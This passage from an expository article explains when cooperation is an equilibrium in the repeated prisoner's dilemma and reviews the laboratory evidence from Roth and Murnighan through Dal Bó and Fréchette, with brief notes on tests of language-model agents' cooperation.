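# Cooperation in repeated games when it is and is not an equilibrium: the human evidence and its use in testing AI agents

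## When cooperation is an equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to selfishness in one round with selfishness in later rounds, so cooperation may become worthwhile even for someone who cares only about their own gain. Whether it does depends on the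 payoffs and on how likely another meeting is, and game theorists can calculate the exact threshold. Since 1978, experimenters have studied whether people, and lately AI systems, behave differently above and below that threshold.

### A single round

Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Four numbers describe what a player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
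|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Defecting earns a player T rather than R if the partner cooperates, and P rather than S if the partner defects. Defection is better in both cases, so it dominates cooperation, and a player can see this without knowing the partner's payoffs or reasoning. If both players follow this argument, each earns P, although both would have preferred the R from mutual cooperation.

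The running example uses the payoffs from a well-known experiment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). New York University students played with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 points, and R was 32, 40 or 48. Raising R makes mutual cooperation more valuable and reduces the gain from defecting against a cooperator, but defection still dominates in a single round at all three values.

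Researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time. The example meets the condition, but only narrowly when R is 32, since 2R is then 64 and T + S is 62.

Comparing experiments that use different points and currencies requires a common scale. Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P turns mutual defection into 0 and mutual cooperation into 1. Two numbers remain:

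- the temptation g = (T − R)/(R − P), the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator;
- the loss ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), the cost of cooperating with a defector.

With R = 40, for instance, g is 10/15, or 0.67, and ℓ is 13/15, or 0.87. The rescaling changes nothing in the theory, but people might react to the raw size of the numbers. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers and found that the factors used for rescaling had no statistically significant effect on cooperation. So g and ℓ seem to summarize the payoffs adequately.

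### Repetition without a known end

Repeating the game does not by itself remove the case for defection. Suppose both players know that round 10 is the last. They defect in round 10, as they would in a single round, because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. In round 9 they can foresee this, and since nothing they do will change it, they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to round 1. It requires only an upper limit on the number of rounds that both players know about, and know the other knows about.

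Real players seldom behave this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that this can be rational, because a small chance of facing a partner who reciprocates can justify cooperating until near the end.

What players know about the game's length therefore matters when interpreting cooperation as a departure from self-interest. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a maximum of 15 rounds, but nobody had told them which round would be the last. If they had known, mutual defection in every round would have been the only equilibrium of the kind defined below. When the length is unknown, conditional cooperation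 can be an equilibrium, so the paper reports the cooperation as a finding about behavior, not as a departure from equilibrium.

Experimenters avoid a known last round by using random termination, a method that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan brought into the laboratory in 1978. After each round, a computer decides at random whether there will be another. The probability that there will be, δ, is called the continuation probability, and it is constant and known to the players. A whole repeated game against the same partner is a supergame, and the single round that it repeats is the stage game. A supergame lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5 and four at δ = 0.75. Actual lengths vary widely. In the 2011 experiment they averaged 1.96 and 4.42 rounds respectively, and the longest supergame lasted 23. In every round, the chances of further rounds are the same as they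 were in round 1, so the players have no known last round from which to begin backward induction.

If each round is followed by another with probability δ, a payoff k rounds away arrives with probability δᵏ. Mathematically, this is the same as a game that never ends, in which players value each round's payoff at δ times the previous round's. The two are less alike in practice. *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) compared four ways of setting up such games, with δ fixed at 0.75. Among the three that used random termination as the theory intends, the standard method, which most of the human evidence relies on, produced the most cooperation.

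### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. Five strategies recur throughout the literature.

- **Always Defect**: defect in every round.
- **Always Cooperate**: cooperate in every round.
- **Grim**: cooperate until either player defects, then defect forever.
- **Tit-for-Tat**: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.
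- **Win-Stay-Lose-Shift**: cooperate first, then cooperate if both players made the same move in the last round and defect if they made different ones. This amounts to repeating a move that earned T or R and changing one that earned P or S.

Any two players who use the last four of these will cooperate in every round, so an observer could tell their strategies apart only after a defection. Suppose one player defects once by mistake. Two Grim players then never cooperate again. Two Tit-for-Tat players take turns defecting on each other. Two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players both defect in the following round, then return to cooperating. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who ran evolutionary simulations for *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), credited the strategy's success both to this ability to correct mistakes and to the fact that a player who uses it and happens to defect on an unconditional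 cooperator will keep defecting.

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching strategies while the other player's strategy stays fixed. This standard is too lenient for repeated games because it covers only the rounds that actually occur. A threat can therefore sustain cooperation even if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it, as long as that player never has to. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by deviating after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

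Two Tit-for-Tat players are in a Nash equilibrium if δ is high enough, but that equilibrium may not be subgame perfect. Suppose R = 40, δ = 0.75 and one player has just defected. Under Tit-for-Tat the other player retaliates, which starts a cycle of alternating defections. The retaliator earns 50, 12, 50, 12 and so on, for an expected total of about 135 points. Letting the defection pass would restore cooperation at 40 points a round, for an expected total of 160. The equilibrium is not subgame perfect in this case because a self-interested player would not carry out the punishment.

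### The threshold

Grim does better on this test, and it yields the threshold on which the experiments rest. Consider a player whose partner uses Grim, with payoffs on the normalized scale. Cooperating forever earns 1 in every round that takes place:

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Defecting earns 1 + g now. The partner then defects forever, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round is worth 0. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

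1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

δ ≥ g/(1 + g) = (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the equilibrium threshold, δSPE. Waiting before defecting does not help, since the player faces the same comparison in every round.

Subgame perfection also requires the punishment to be a best reply once somebody has defected. It is, because each Grim player then expects the other to defect forever, so cooperating in any round would only lower their own payoff by ℓ. This argument assumes that Grim players cooperate "until either player defects", so that both switch to defection at the same time. Some definitions, including the one in the 2011 paper, have a Grim player react only to the partner's defections. Under those definitions, a player who has just defected is supposed to cooperate in the next round while the partner punishes, which is not a best reply.

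No strategy can support mutual cooperation at a lower δ than Grim. A player who always defects earns at least 0 in each round, so the harshest possible punishment is 0 forever, which Grim imposes. Milder punishments require a higher δ. Against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, a defector loses one round of mutual cooperation, worth δ when discounted to the round of the defection, so the strategy deters defection only if δ is at least g. With R = 40, the minimum δ is 0.67, compared with 0.40 for Grim.

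For the running example the threshold works out as follows.

| R | g | ℓ | δSPE | Mutual cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Mutual cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 18/25 = 0.72 | not an equilibrium | an equilibrium |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 10/25 = 0.40 | an equilibrium | an equilibrium |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 2/25 = 0.08 | an equilibrium | an equilibrium |

With R = 32, a defector gains 18 points at once and loses 7 in each later round. At δ = 0.5, the supergame will last one more round on average, so the expected loss is 7 points and defecting is still profitable. At δ = 0.75, it will last three more rounds on average, and the expected loss of 21 points exceeds the gain.

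The formula does not include the loss ℓ, because neither player bears it if both cooperate throughout. The loss would matter a great deal to a player who was unsure whether the partner would cooperate, so later researchers added a second, more demanding criterion, risk dominance.

These numbers are calculated on the assumption that players are risk neutral and care only about their own points. Dal Bó and Fréchette judged that the degree of risk aversion typical of experimental subjects would not alter their results. The second assumption matters more. If two players each value a point for the partner at half a point of their own, then with R = 32 mutual cooperation is worth 48 to each of them, mutual defection 37.5, and defecting on a cooperator 56. The threshold for δ falls from 0.72 to 0.43, so cooperation at δ = 0.5 is an equilibrium given what these players value, although it is not one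 in points alone.

Below the threshold, mutual cooperation in every round cannot be an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may still include some cooperation. Fréchette and Yuksel used a game with T = 48, R = 24, P = 20 and S = 12, in which mutual cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.86. Taking turns, with one player cooperating while the other defects, requires only (P − S)/(T − P), or about 0.29. At their δ of 0.75, alternation was therefore an equilibrium but mutual cooperation was not. In the running example, alternation requires a δ of at least 13/25, or 0.52. The game with R = 32 and δ = 0.5 falls just short of this, and defection is the only equilibrium action there. That game is a clean test case because a player who cares only about points, and expects the same of the partner, has no reason to cooperate in it.

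### Many equilibria

Above the threshold, the problem is instead that there are too many equilibria. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the version of the folk theorem that applies here. For any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some mixture of outcomes, and that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on them, some subgame perfect equilibrium yields that pair if δ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lowest payoff a player can force on a partner is P.

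The proof is easy in this case because P is also what both players earn in the equilibrium of a single round, so an earlier argument by the economist James Friedman is sufficient. The players follow whatever pattern produces the desired payoffs, and if either departs from it, both defect forever. The pattern could be cooperation in every round, cooperation in two rounds out of three, or an unequal arrangement in which one player occasionally defects and the other tolerates it. In the running example, δ does not need to be close to 1. All such payoffs are already available in equilibrium in the five games of the table where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

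Both players playing Always Defect is also an equilibrium at every δ, even when another round is almost certain. Against a partner who will defect whatever happens, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by ℓ now and gains nothing later. This holds after any history, so the pair of strategies is subgame perfect. Raising δ past the threshold adds cooperative equilibria but does not remove this one. Theorists have been unhappy with this multiplicity of equilibria, which Jean Tirole called "an embarrassment of riches".

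Cooperation rates can vary widely even when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play supergames against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0 and δ = 0.8. Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium because δ was well above the threshold of 7/20, or 0.35. When the two sides could not communicate, the model opened with cooperation in at least 98% of supergames, but the people cooperated in only 49% of rounds, and in the best-fitting mix of strategies about 40% of them always defected. When people could exchange messages with the model before each supergame, they cooperated in 84% of rounds, although the payoffs, δ and the set of equilibria were the same.

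Above the threshold, cooperation is possible in equilibrium but not guaranteed, so experiments are needed to find out how often it occurs and why. A player who cooperates in 80% of rounds with R = 48 and δ = 0.75 may have worked out that cooperating earns more against a partner who reciprocates, or may care about the partner's earnings without having worked out any strategy. We can't tell which from this rate alone, but we might from rates across several games, because a self-interested player has a reason to cooperate in some games but not in others, such as the one with R = 32 and δ = 0.5.

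## 1978 to 2005: does the chance of another round raise cooperation?

*Equilibrium Behavior and Repeated Play of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Roth and Murnighan, 1978) was the first laboratory test of whether people cooperate more when another round is more likely. Its payoffs correspond to g = ℓ = 0.5 on the normalized scale, which puts the equilibrium threshold at one third. Subjects played one supergame at each of three continuation probabilities, 0.105, 0.5 and 0.895, of which only the first is below the threshold.

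Roth and Murnighan had every subject play against an experimenter using Tit-for-Tat, so that differences between opponents could not affect the results. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) quotes what subjects were told, which was that their opponent was programmed, but not which strategy it would use. The best player won a prize, but subjects earned no money for each point.

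In the first round, 19% of subjects cooperated at the lowest continuation probability (δ), 29.75% at the middle one and 36.36% at the highest. This increase is small given the incentives. Against Tit-for-Tat at δ = 0.895, cooperating throughout earns about 9.5 on the normalized scale and defecting throughout only 1.5, yet nearly two thirds of subjects defected in the first round.

*Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Murnighan and Roth, 1983) reports a larger experiment by the same researchers, with twelve payoff matrices and two opponent strategies, Tit-for-Tat and Grim. They told subjects they would meet a different person in each of three sessions, but the experimenter was again the opponent in every game. This time first-round cooperation did not rise steadily with δ.

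| First-round cooperation (%) | Roth and Murnighan, 1978 | Murnighan and Roth, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.105 | 19 | 17.83 |
| δ = 0.5 | 29.75 | 37.48 |
| δ = 0.895 | 36.36 | 29.07 |

The 1983 figures are averages over all twelve matrices, but the effect of δ depended on the payoffs. Murnighan and Roth compared several models of how people play, and the one based on equilibrium best predicted how the effect varied with the payoffs. So the theory did better than the averages suggest. Still, in a 1995 review, Roth wrote that the 1978 results "remain equivocal".

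Two experiments from the 1990s found small effects in the predicted direction. Feinberg and Husted (1993), in *An Experimental Test of Discount-Rate Effects on Collusive Behaviour in Duopoly Markets*, presented the dilemma as a market with two firms and discounted payoffs each period at a rate of 25 or 150 percent. Collusion was less likely at the higher rate. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1994), in *Repeated Play, Cooperation and Coordination*, studied contributions to a public good by people who did not know each other's costs. People contributed 29% of the time when they met once and 40% when they met repeatedly. The repeated games lasted at least 20 rounds, with a 0.9 chance of each further round after that.

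### Separating the future from the length of the game

Dal Bó argued in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) that these experiments could not settle the question. In the 1978 and 1983 studies, an experimenter who always followed the same strategy might have influenced how subjects played. A more serious problem was that earnings were not proportional to points. Subjects were in effect playing a constant-sum game, in which one person's gain is another's loss and players gain nothing from mutual cooperation.

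People can still respond strongly to δ when they play a programmed opponent, if they know what it will do. Duffy and colleagues told students they were playing a computer that used Grim. The payoffs made cooperation the best reply at any δ above 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. The students also played a series of supergames, so knowing the opponent's strategy may not explain all of the difference from the 1978 experiment.

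Raising only the continuation probability δ also makes the game longer on average, and people might cooperate more in longer games even when they know which round is the last. More cooperation at a higher δ would then be weak evidence that people respond to the threat of future punishment. Dal Bó therefore compared games that ended at random with games that had a fixed number of rounds, set to match the expected length of the random games.

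He ran eight sessions in 2001 and 2002 with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In four sessions, a subject rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the supergame continued. The continuation probability was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the expected length was one, two or four rounds. In the other four sessions, supergames lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and all the subjects knew this.

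Each subject played supergames of all three lengths, in increasing order in half of the sessions and in decreasing order in the rest, with five to ten paid supergames at each length. No two subjects met in more than one supergame, and the pairing ensured that subjects' choices could not influence, even indirectly, the people they met later. Subjects therefore had no reason to build a reputation across supergames. They received a $5 fee plus a dollar for every 200 points, and took home $18.94 on average.

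Most of the learning seemed to happen in the first three supergames at each length, so Dal Bó based his main results on the later ones. With random endings, people cooperated in about 9% of choices at δ = 0, 27% at δ = 1/2 and 38% at δ = 3/4. That is a fourfold increase. In the 1978 and 1983 experiments, first-round cooperation less than doubled, even though δ varied over a wider range.

| Cooperation (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
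|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, random ending (δ = 0) | 9.2 | | | |
| One round, fixed | 10.3 | | | |
| Two rounds expected (δ = 1/2) | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Two rounds, fixed | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |
| Four rounds expected (δ = 3/4) | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Four rounds, fixed | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |

In round 1, subjects with a random ending cooperated more than subjects with the matching fixed ending, although both could expect the same number of rounds. By round 4 the gap had widened to 24 percentage points. Subjects who knew that round 4 was the last cooperated about as often as people who met only once, while those who might still meet again cooperated more than three times as often. When Dal Bó asked people in a separate experiment to estimate how long a random game would last, 92.7% of the estimates were correct or too low, so the extra cooperation did not come simply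 from overestimating the game's length.

However, length also mattered on its own. Going from one fixed round to four raised first-round cooperation by 24 points, and going from δ = 0 to δ = 3/4 raised it by 37. About two thirds of the increase appeared even when players knew which round was last, which Kreps and colleagues' explanation of cooperation in fixed games could account for. The effect of a possible further round is clearer in the two-round games, where adding a second fixed round raised cooperation by only 3 points, while an uncertain ending with an expected length of two rounds raised it by 22.

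### Two payoff matrices, one on each side of the threshold

Cooperation might rise smoothly with δ whatever the payoffs, so the finding that people respond to δ does not show that the equilibrium threshold matters. To test whether it does, Dal Bó used two payoff matrices, PD1 and PD2, whose thresholds lie just above and just below 1/2.

| | T | R | P | S | g | ℓ | δSPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
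| PD1 | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 35/65 = 0.54 |
| PD2 | 100 | 75 | 45 | 10 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 25/55 = 0.45 |

At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome in PD2 but not in PD1. Taking turns is an equilibrium outcome in PD1 but not in PD2, because it requires a δ of at least 0.38 in PD1 and 0.64 in PD2. The theory therefore predicts more rounds of mutual cooperation in PD2 and more rounds in which exactly one player cooperates in PD1.

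| Random endings | Both cooperate (%) | One cooperates (%) | Neither cooperates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0, PD1 | 2.98 | 20.83 | 76.19 |
| δ = 0, PD2 | 0.27 | 13.98 | 85.75 |
| δ = 1/2, PD1 | 3.17 | 28.57 | 68.25 |
| δ = 1/2, PD2 | 18.83 | 25.50 | 55.67 |
| δ = 3/4, PD1 | 20.68 | 30.34 | 48.98 |
| δ = 3/4, PD2 | 25.64 | 26.03 | 48.33 |

The results fit the first prediction well. At δ = 1/2, both players cooperated in almost 19% of rounds in PD2 and in about 3% in PD1. In one-shot play, the PD2 subjects cooperated less than the PD1 subjects, so the gap was not due to their being more cooperative in general. At δ = 3/4, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both games, the gap shrank to 5 percentage points.

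The higher reward for mutual cooperation in PD2 is not an obvious alternative explanation either, because mutual defection also earns 10 points more there, and the difference between the two is 30 points in both games. The values of g and ℓ are swapped between the games, so in PD2 a player gains less by defecting on a cooperator and loses more by cooperating with a defector. People cooperated more in PD1 at δ = 0, where that loss is smaller, and more in PD2 at δ = 1/2, where that gain is smaller.

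The evidence for turn-taking was weak. Exactly one player cooperated in 28.57% of rounds in PD1 and 25.50% in PD2, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.505). An index of alternation, which equals 100 when players only take turns evenly, averaged 12.86 in PD1 and 7.26 in PD2. Dal Bó pointed out that turn-taking is hard to arrange without communication, and that it is much less obvious that turn-taking is an equilibrium in PD1 than that mutual cooperation is one in PD2. He had displayed a new random number on a screen every ten seconds to help players coordinate, but they ignored it.

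The comparison of the two matrices is based on only four sessions, with 198 people in all, and covers just two games near the threshold. The significance tests allow for dependence between one person's choices, but not between the choices of different people in the same session. Even in PD2 at δ = 1/2, where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, both players defected in more than half of the rounds.

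### The effect of experience

Dal Bó changed several things at once from the experiments of 1978 and 1983: subjects played each other, earned money in proportion to their points and played many supergames. Dal Bó and Fréchette later judged that playing many supergames was the main reason for the larger effect. In their pooled data, δ has a modest effect on cooperation in people's first supergame and an effect several times larger by their fifteenth.

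The 2005 experiment shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the first paid supergame at each continuation probability, people cooperated in 26% of choices at δ = 0 and 40% at δ = 3/4, a ratio of about one and a half. By the seventh, the last that every random-ending session reached, the figures were 6% and 44%. An experiment that stopped after one supergame would have shown a response to δ about as weak as the one in 1978.

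Much of this change came from people who stopped cooperating where it was not profitable. Between the first and seventh supergames, cooperation also fell from 20% to 12% in the fixed two-round games and from 32% to 16% in the fixed four-round games. At δ = 3/4, cooperation dropped to 28% in the second and third supergames before recovering. Most of the early cooperation in one-shot games disappeared within a few supergames, so it is poor evidence of a settled preference for cooperating. The 5% or so that remained might reflect such a preference or error.

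Economics majors, who made up 22% of the subjects, tended to cooperate less than the others in one-shot and fixed-length games, where defection is the only equilibrium action, but about as much as the others when the ending was random.

Experience did not always lead to cooperation where cooperation was possible. At δ = 1/2, cooperation showed no clear trend with experience and depended heavily on the order of play. Subjects cooperated in 15% of choices if they had played one-shot games first, compared with 38% if they had first played games with δ = 3/4. Dal Bó compared this to a coordination game, in which players do best by matching what others do and use the past to predict what that will be. On this view, subjects who had just seen a lot of defection expected more of it and defected themselves, even in a game where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium.

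## 2011: why being an equilibrium is not enough

Many players in the 2005 experiment defected even where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, and that could be sensible. In PD2 at δ = 1/2, a player whose partner plays Grim expects 150 points from cooperating throughout and 145 from defecting throughout, so cooperating gains 5 points. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating in round 1 loses 35 points and gains nothing later. A player who cares only about points should therefore cooperate only if they are at least 87.5% sure that the partner plays Grim.

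The equilibrium threshold, δSPE, does not depend on the loss ℓ, so it leaves out this risk. Economists use the term "strategic uncertainty" for a player's doubt about the partner's strategy. Two experiments published in 2011 tested criteria that take it into account. One was Dal Bó and Fréchette's, the source of the running example, and the other appeared in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011).

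### Reducing the game to two strategies

A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, which makes it hard to describe everything a player might be unsure about. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (2015), a paper that began circulating in 2001, compared cooperation with Always Defect alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette followed them. The player chooses between Grim and Always Defect at the start, and expects the partner to choose between the same two. On the normalized scale, the player's expected total payoffs are:

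| | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Grim** | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| **Player plays Always Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

A Grim player who meets Always Defect loses ℓ in round 1, and both defect in every later round. Ghidoni and Suetens (2019) point out in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* that when δ is above δSPE, the choice between Grim and Always Defect is a stag hunt. Both players choosing Grim is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Always Defect. Players earn more in the first, but a player who chooses Grim when the other chooses Always Defect earns the least.

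Let p be the probability that the partner plays Grim. Grim is at least as good as Always Defect if

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988 as a way of choosing between equilibria. In a symmetric game with two strategies, a strategy is risk dominant if it is the better choice against a partner equally likely to use either. Setting p = 1/2 and multiplying by 2 gives 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + ℓ, or

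δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

This is the risk-dominance threshold, δRD. Since ℓ is positive, it is always higher than δSPE.

One can also keep δ fixed and solve for p. The result is the probability at which the player is indifferent between the two strategies, which Dal Bó and Fréchette call the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect:

SizeBAD = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

Always Defect is the better choice when p is below this value, and Grim is better when p is above it. At δ = δSPE the formula gives 1. For any lower δ, Always Defect is better whatever the player believes, so Dal Bó and Fréchette set SizeBAD to 1. Cooperation is risk dominant when SizeBAD is below 1/2. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) emphasizes that SizeBAD also measures how risk dominant cooperation is, since it is the confidence in the partner that a player needs before cooperating is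 worthwhile.

Replacing Grim with Tit-for-Tat gives the same table and formulas, because Tit-for-Tat also loses ℓ just once against Always Defect and cooperates throughout with a copy of itself. More forgiving strategies would lose more against Always Defect. Blonski and Spagnolo showed that if any cooperative strategy risk dominates Always Defect, Grim does too.

### Six games in three classes

In the running example, a player who cooperates with a partner who always defects loses P − S = 13 points in each of the six games. The gain from cooperating with a partner who plays Grim differs between games. With R = 40 and δ = 0.5, cooperating throughout earns 80 points on average and defecting throughout earns 75. The player stands to gain 5 points or lose 13, so cooperating is worthwhile only if p is at least 13/18, or about 0.72.

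| δ | R | δSPE | δRD | Gain if partner plays Grim (points) | SizeBAD | Mutual cooperation is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −11 | 1 | not an equilibrium |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 5 | 0.72 | an equilibrium, not risk dominant |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 21 | 0.38 | an equilibrium and risk dominant |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 3 | 0.81 | an equilibrium, not risk dominant |
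| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 35 | 0.27 | an equilibrium and risk dominant |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 67 | 0.16 | an equilibrium and risk dominant |

Risk dominance divides the five games in which cooperation is an equilibrium, and SizeBAD puts those five in order.

### What experienced players did

Dal Bó and Fréchette ran 18 sessions with 266 undergraduates between July 2005 and March 2006. Each session used one of the six games, and each game had three sessions of 12 to 20 people. The computer randomly paired people again after every supergame, and the session ended with the first supergame to finish after 50 minutes. Each person played between 23 and 77 supergames, compared with one per continuation probability in the 1978 experiment. Each point was worth $0.006, and people earned $25.95 on average.

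Because pairing was random, two people could meet again in a later supergame, which Dal Bó's 2005 design had ruled out. Cooperation did not survive in the game where it was not an equilibrium, though it should have if the chance of meeting again had encouraged people to build reputations.

The first two columns of results in the table below show the percentage of people who cooperated in round 1. The last two, from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2007 working paper, show the percentage who cooperated in every round of a supergame. "Early" supergames began in the first 10 rounds of a session, and "late" ones began after about 110 rounds.

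| δ | R | Round 1, first supergame | Round 1, all supergames | Every round, early | Every round, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 34 | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 54 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 57 | 39 | 35 | 37 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 34 | 26 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 37 | 61 | 21 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 57 | 85 | 31 | 92 |

In the first supergame, cooperation hardly responded to the incentives. With R = 40, more people cooperated at δ = 0.5 than at δ = 0.75, and with R = 32 the rates were equal. Over all supergames, cooperation rose with δ at every value of R, and with R at both values of δ.

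When cooperation was not an equilibrium, people learned to defect. Round-1 cooperation fell from 29% in the earliest supergames to 5.5% in those that began between rounds 111 and 120, and it declined in all three sessions. These late rates are about as low as those in one-shot games. If many of these students had valued cooperation for its own sake, I would expect more of them to have kept cooperating.

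In the two games where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, experience did not raise cooperation either. Round-1 cooperation started at 31%, dropped to 14% after about 30 rounds and recovered only to 22% by rounds 111 to 120. In the three risk-dominant games, round-1 cooperation rose from 47% to 71%.

The sessions behind that average differed widely. With R = 48 and δ = 0.75, all three sessions reached high levels of cooperation, and nobody defected in every round of the late supergames. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, where cooperation is also risk dominant, about half of the players defected in every round, both at the start of the session and late in it. Cooperation was higher in the last supergame than in the first in six of the nine sessions where it was risk dominant, and lower in the other three. Among all 15 sessions where cooperation was an equilibrium, it was higher in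 seven and lower in eight. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that being an equilibrium may be necessary for cooperation to take hold among experienced players, but is not sufficient, even when cooperation is also risk dominant.

SizeBAD predicted cooperation better than either yes-or-no condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette used it to predict whether each person cooperated in round 1 of their last supergame, and people cooperated less where it was larger. Once they had included it, indicators for equilibrium and risk dominance had no significant effect. SizeBAD also did better than the distance between δ and the equilibrium threshold. That distance is greater in the game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5 (0.42) than in the one with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 (0.35), so it predicts more cooperation in the first. SizeBAD correctly predicts more in the second, where the cooperation rate was 61%, compared with 39% in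 the first. It did not rank every game correctly, since people cooperated somewhat more where SizeBAD was 0.81 than where it was 0.72.

SizeBAD might matter because people learn from the partners they meet. If the share of cooperative partners in a session is above SizeBAD, cooperating earns more than defecting, and people who notice this should cooperate more; if the share is below it, cooperation should decline. With R = 40 and δ = 0.5, 54% of people cooperated at the start, below the SizeBAD of 72%, and cooperation collapsed. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, only 37% cooperated at the start, but SizeBAD was 27%, and cooperation grew. The game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5 fits less well. Cooperation started at 57%, well above the SizeBAD of 38%, but round-1 cooperation still fell to an average of 39%.

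Other evidence from the experiment supports the idea that people were learning about each other. In all six games, people were 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and in most of the games they were also more likely to do so after a long supergame. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to these choices and simulated 1,000 sessions of each game, each far longer than the real ones. In the simulations, cooperation became almost universal with R = 48 and δ = 0.75. It fell close to one-shot levels in the games where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5 it stayed at around 40%, so more practice would probably not have brought those players to full cooperation.

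### The same threshold from axioms

Blonski and colleagues reached δRD without assuming anything about strategies or beliefs. They asked what properties a reasonable criterion for cooperation should have. Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, lists their five axioms, which amount to the following:

- Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference.
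- For any given payoffs there is a threshold for δ above which players are likely to cooperate.
- The threshold approaches 1 as the sucker's payoff S falls without limit, and approaches δSPE as S rises toward P.
- The three differences R − P, T − R and P − S each make a separate, additive contribution.
- T − R and P − S carry equal weight.

The equilibrium condition can be written as δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which means that the value of future cooperation must cover g, the temptation to defect now. By the third axiom, this is the right condition when cooperating with a defector brings no loss. The fourth axiom adds any such loss, ℓ, to the temptation, and the fifth gives the two equal weight. The condition becomes δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + ℓ, which rearranges to δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

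The first three axioms are hard to object to, but equal weight is a substantial assumption. Dal Bó's two matrices from 2005 have g and ℓ swapped, so they share a δRD of 2/3, and the criterion treats them as equivalent. People reached mutual cooperation about equally often in the two at δ = 3/4, but at δ = 1/2 they reached it far more often in PD2, a difference that the equilibrium threshold predicts and δRD does not.

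### Games with a large loss

Changing ℓ while holding g and δ fixed is the most direct test of whether ℓ matters, because δSPE stays the same. Blonski and colleagues ran games in which ℓ was as high as 8. The cooperation rates below are from round 1 of the seventh supergame in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data.

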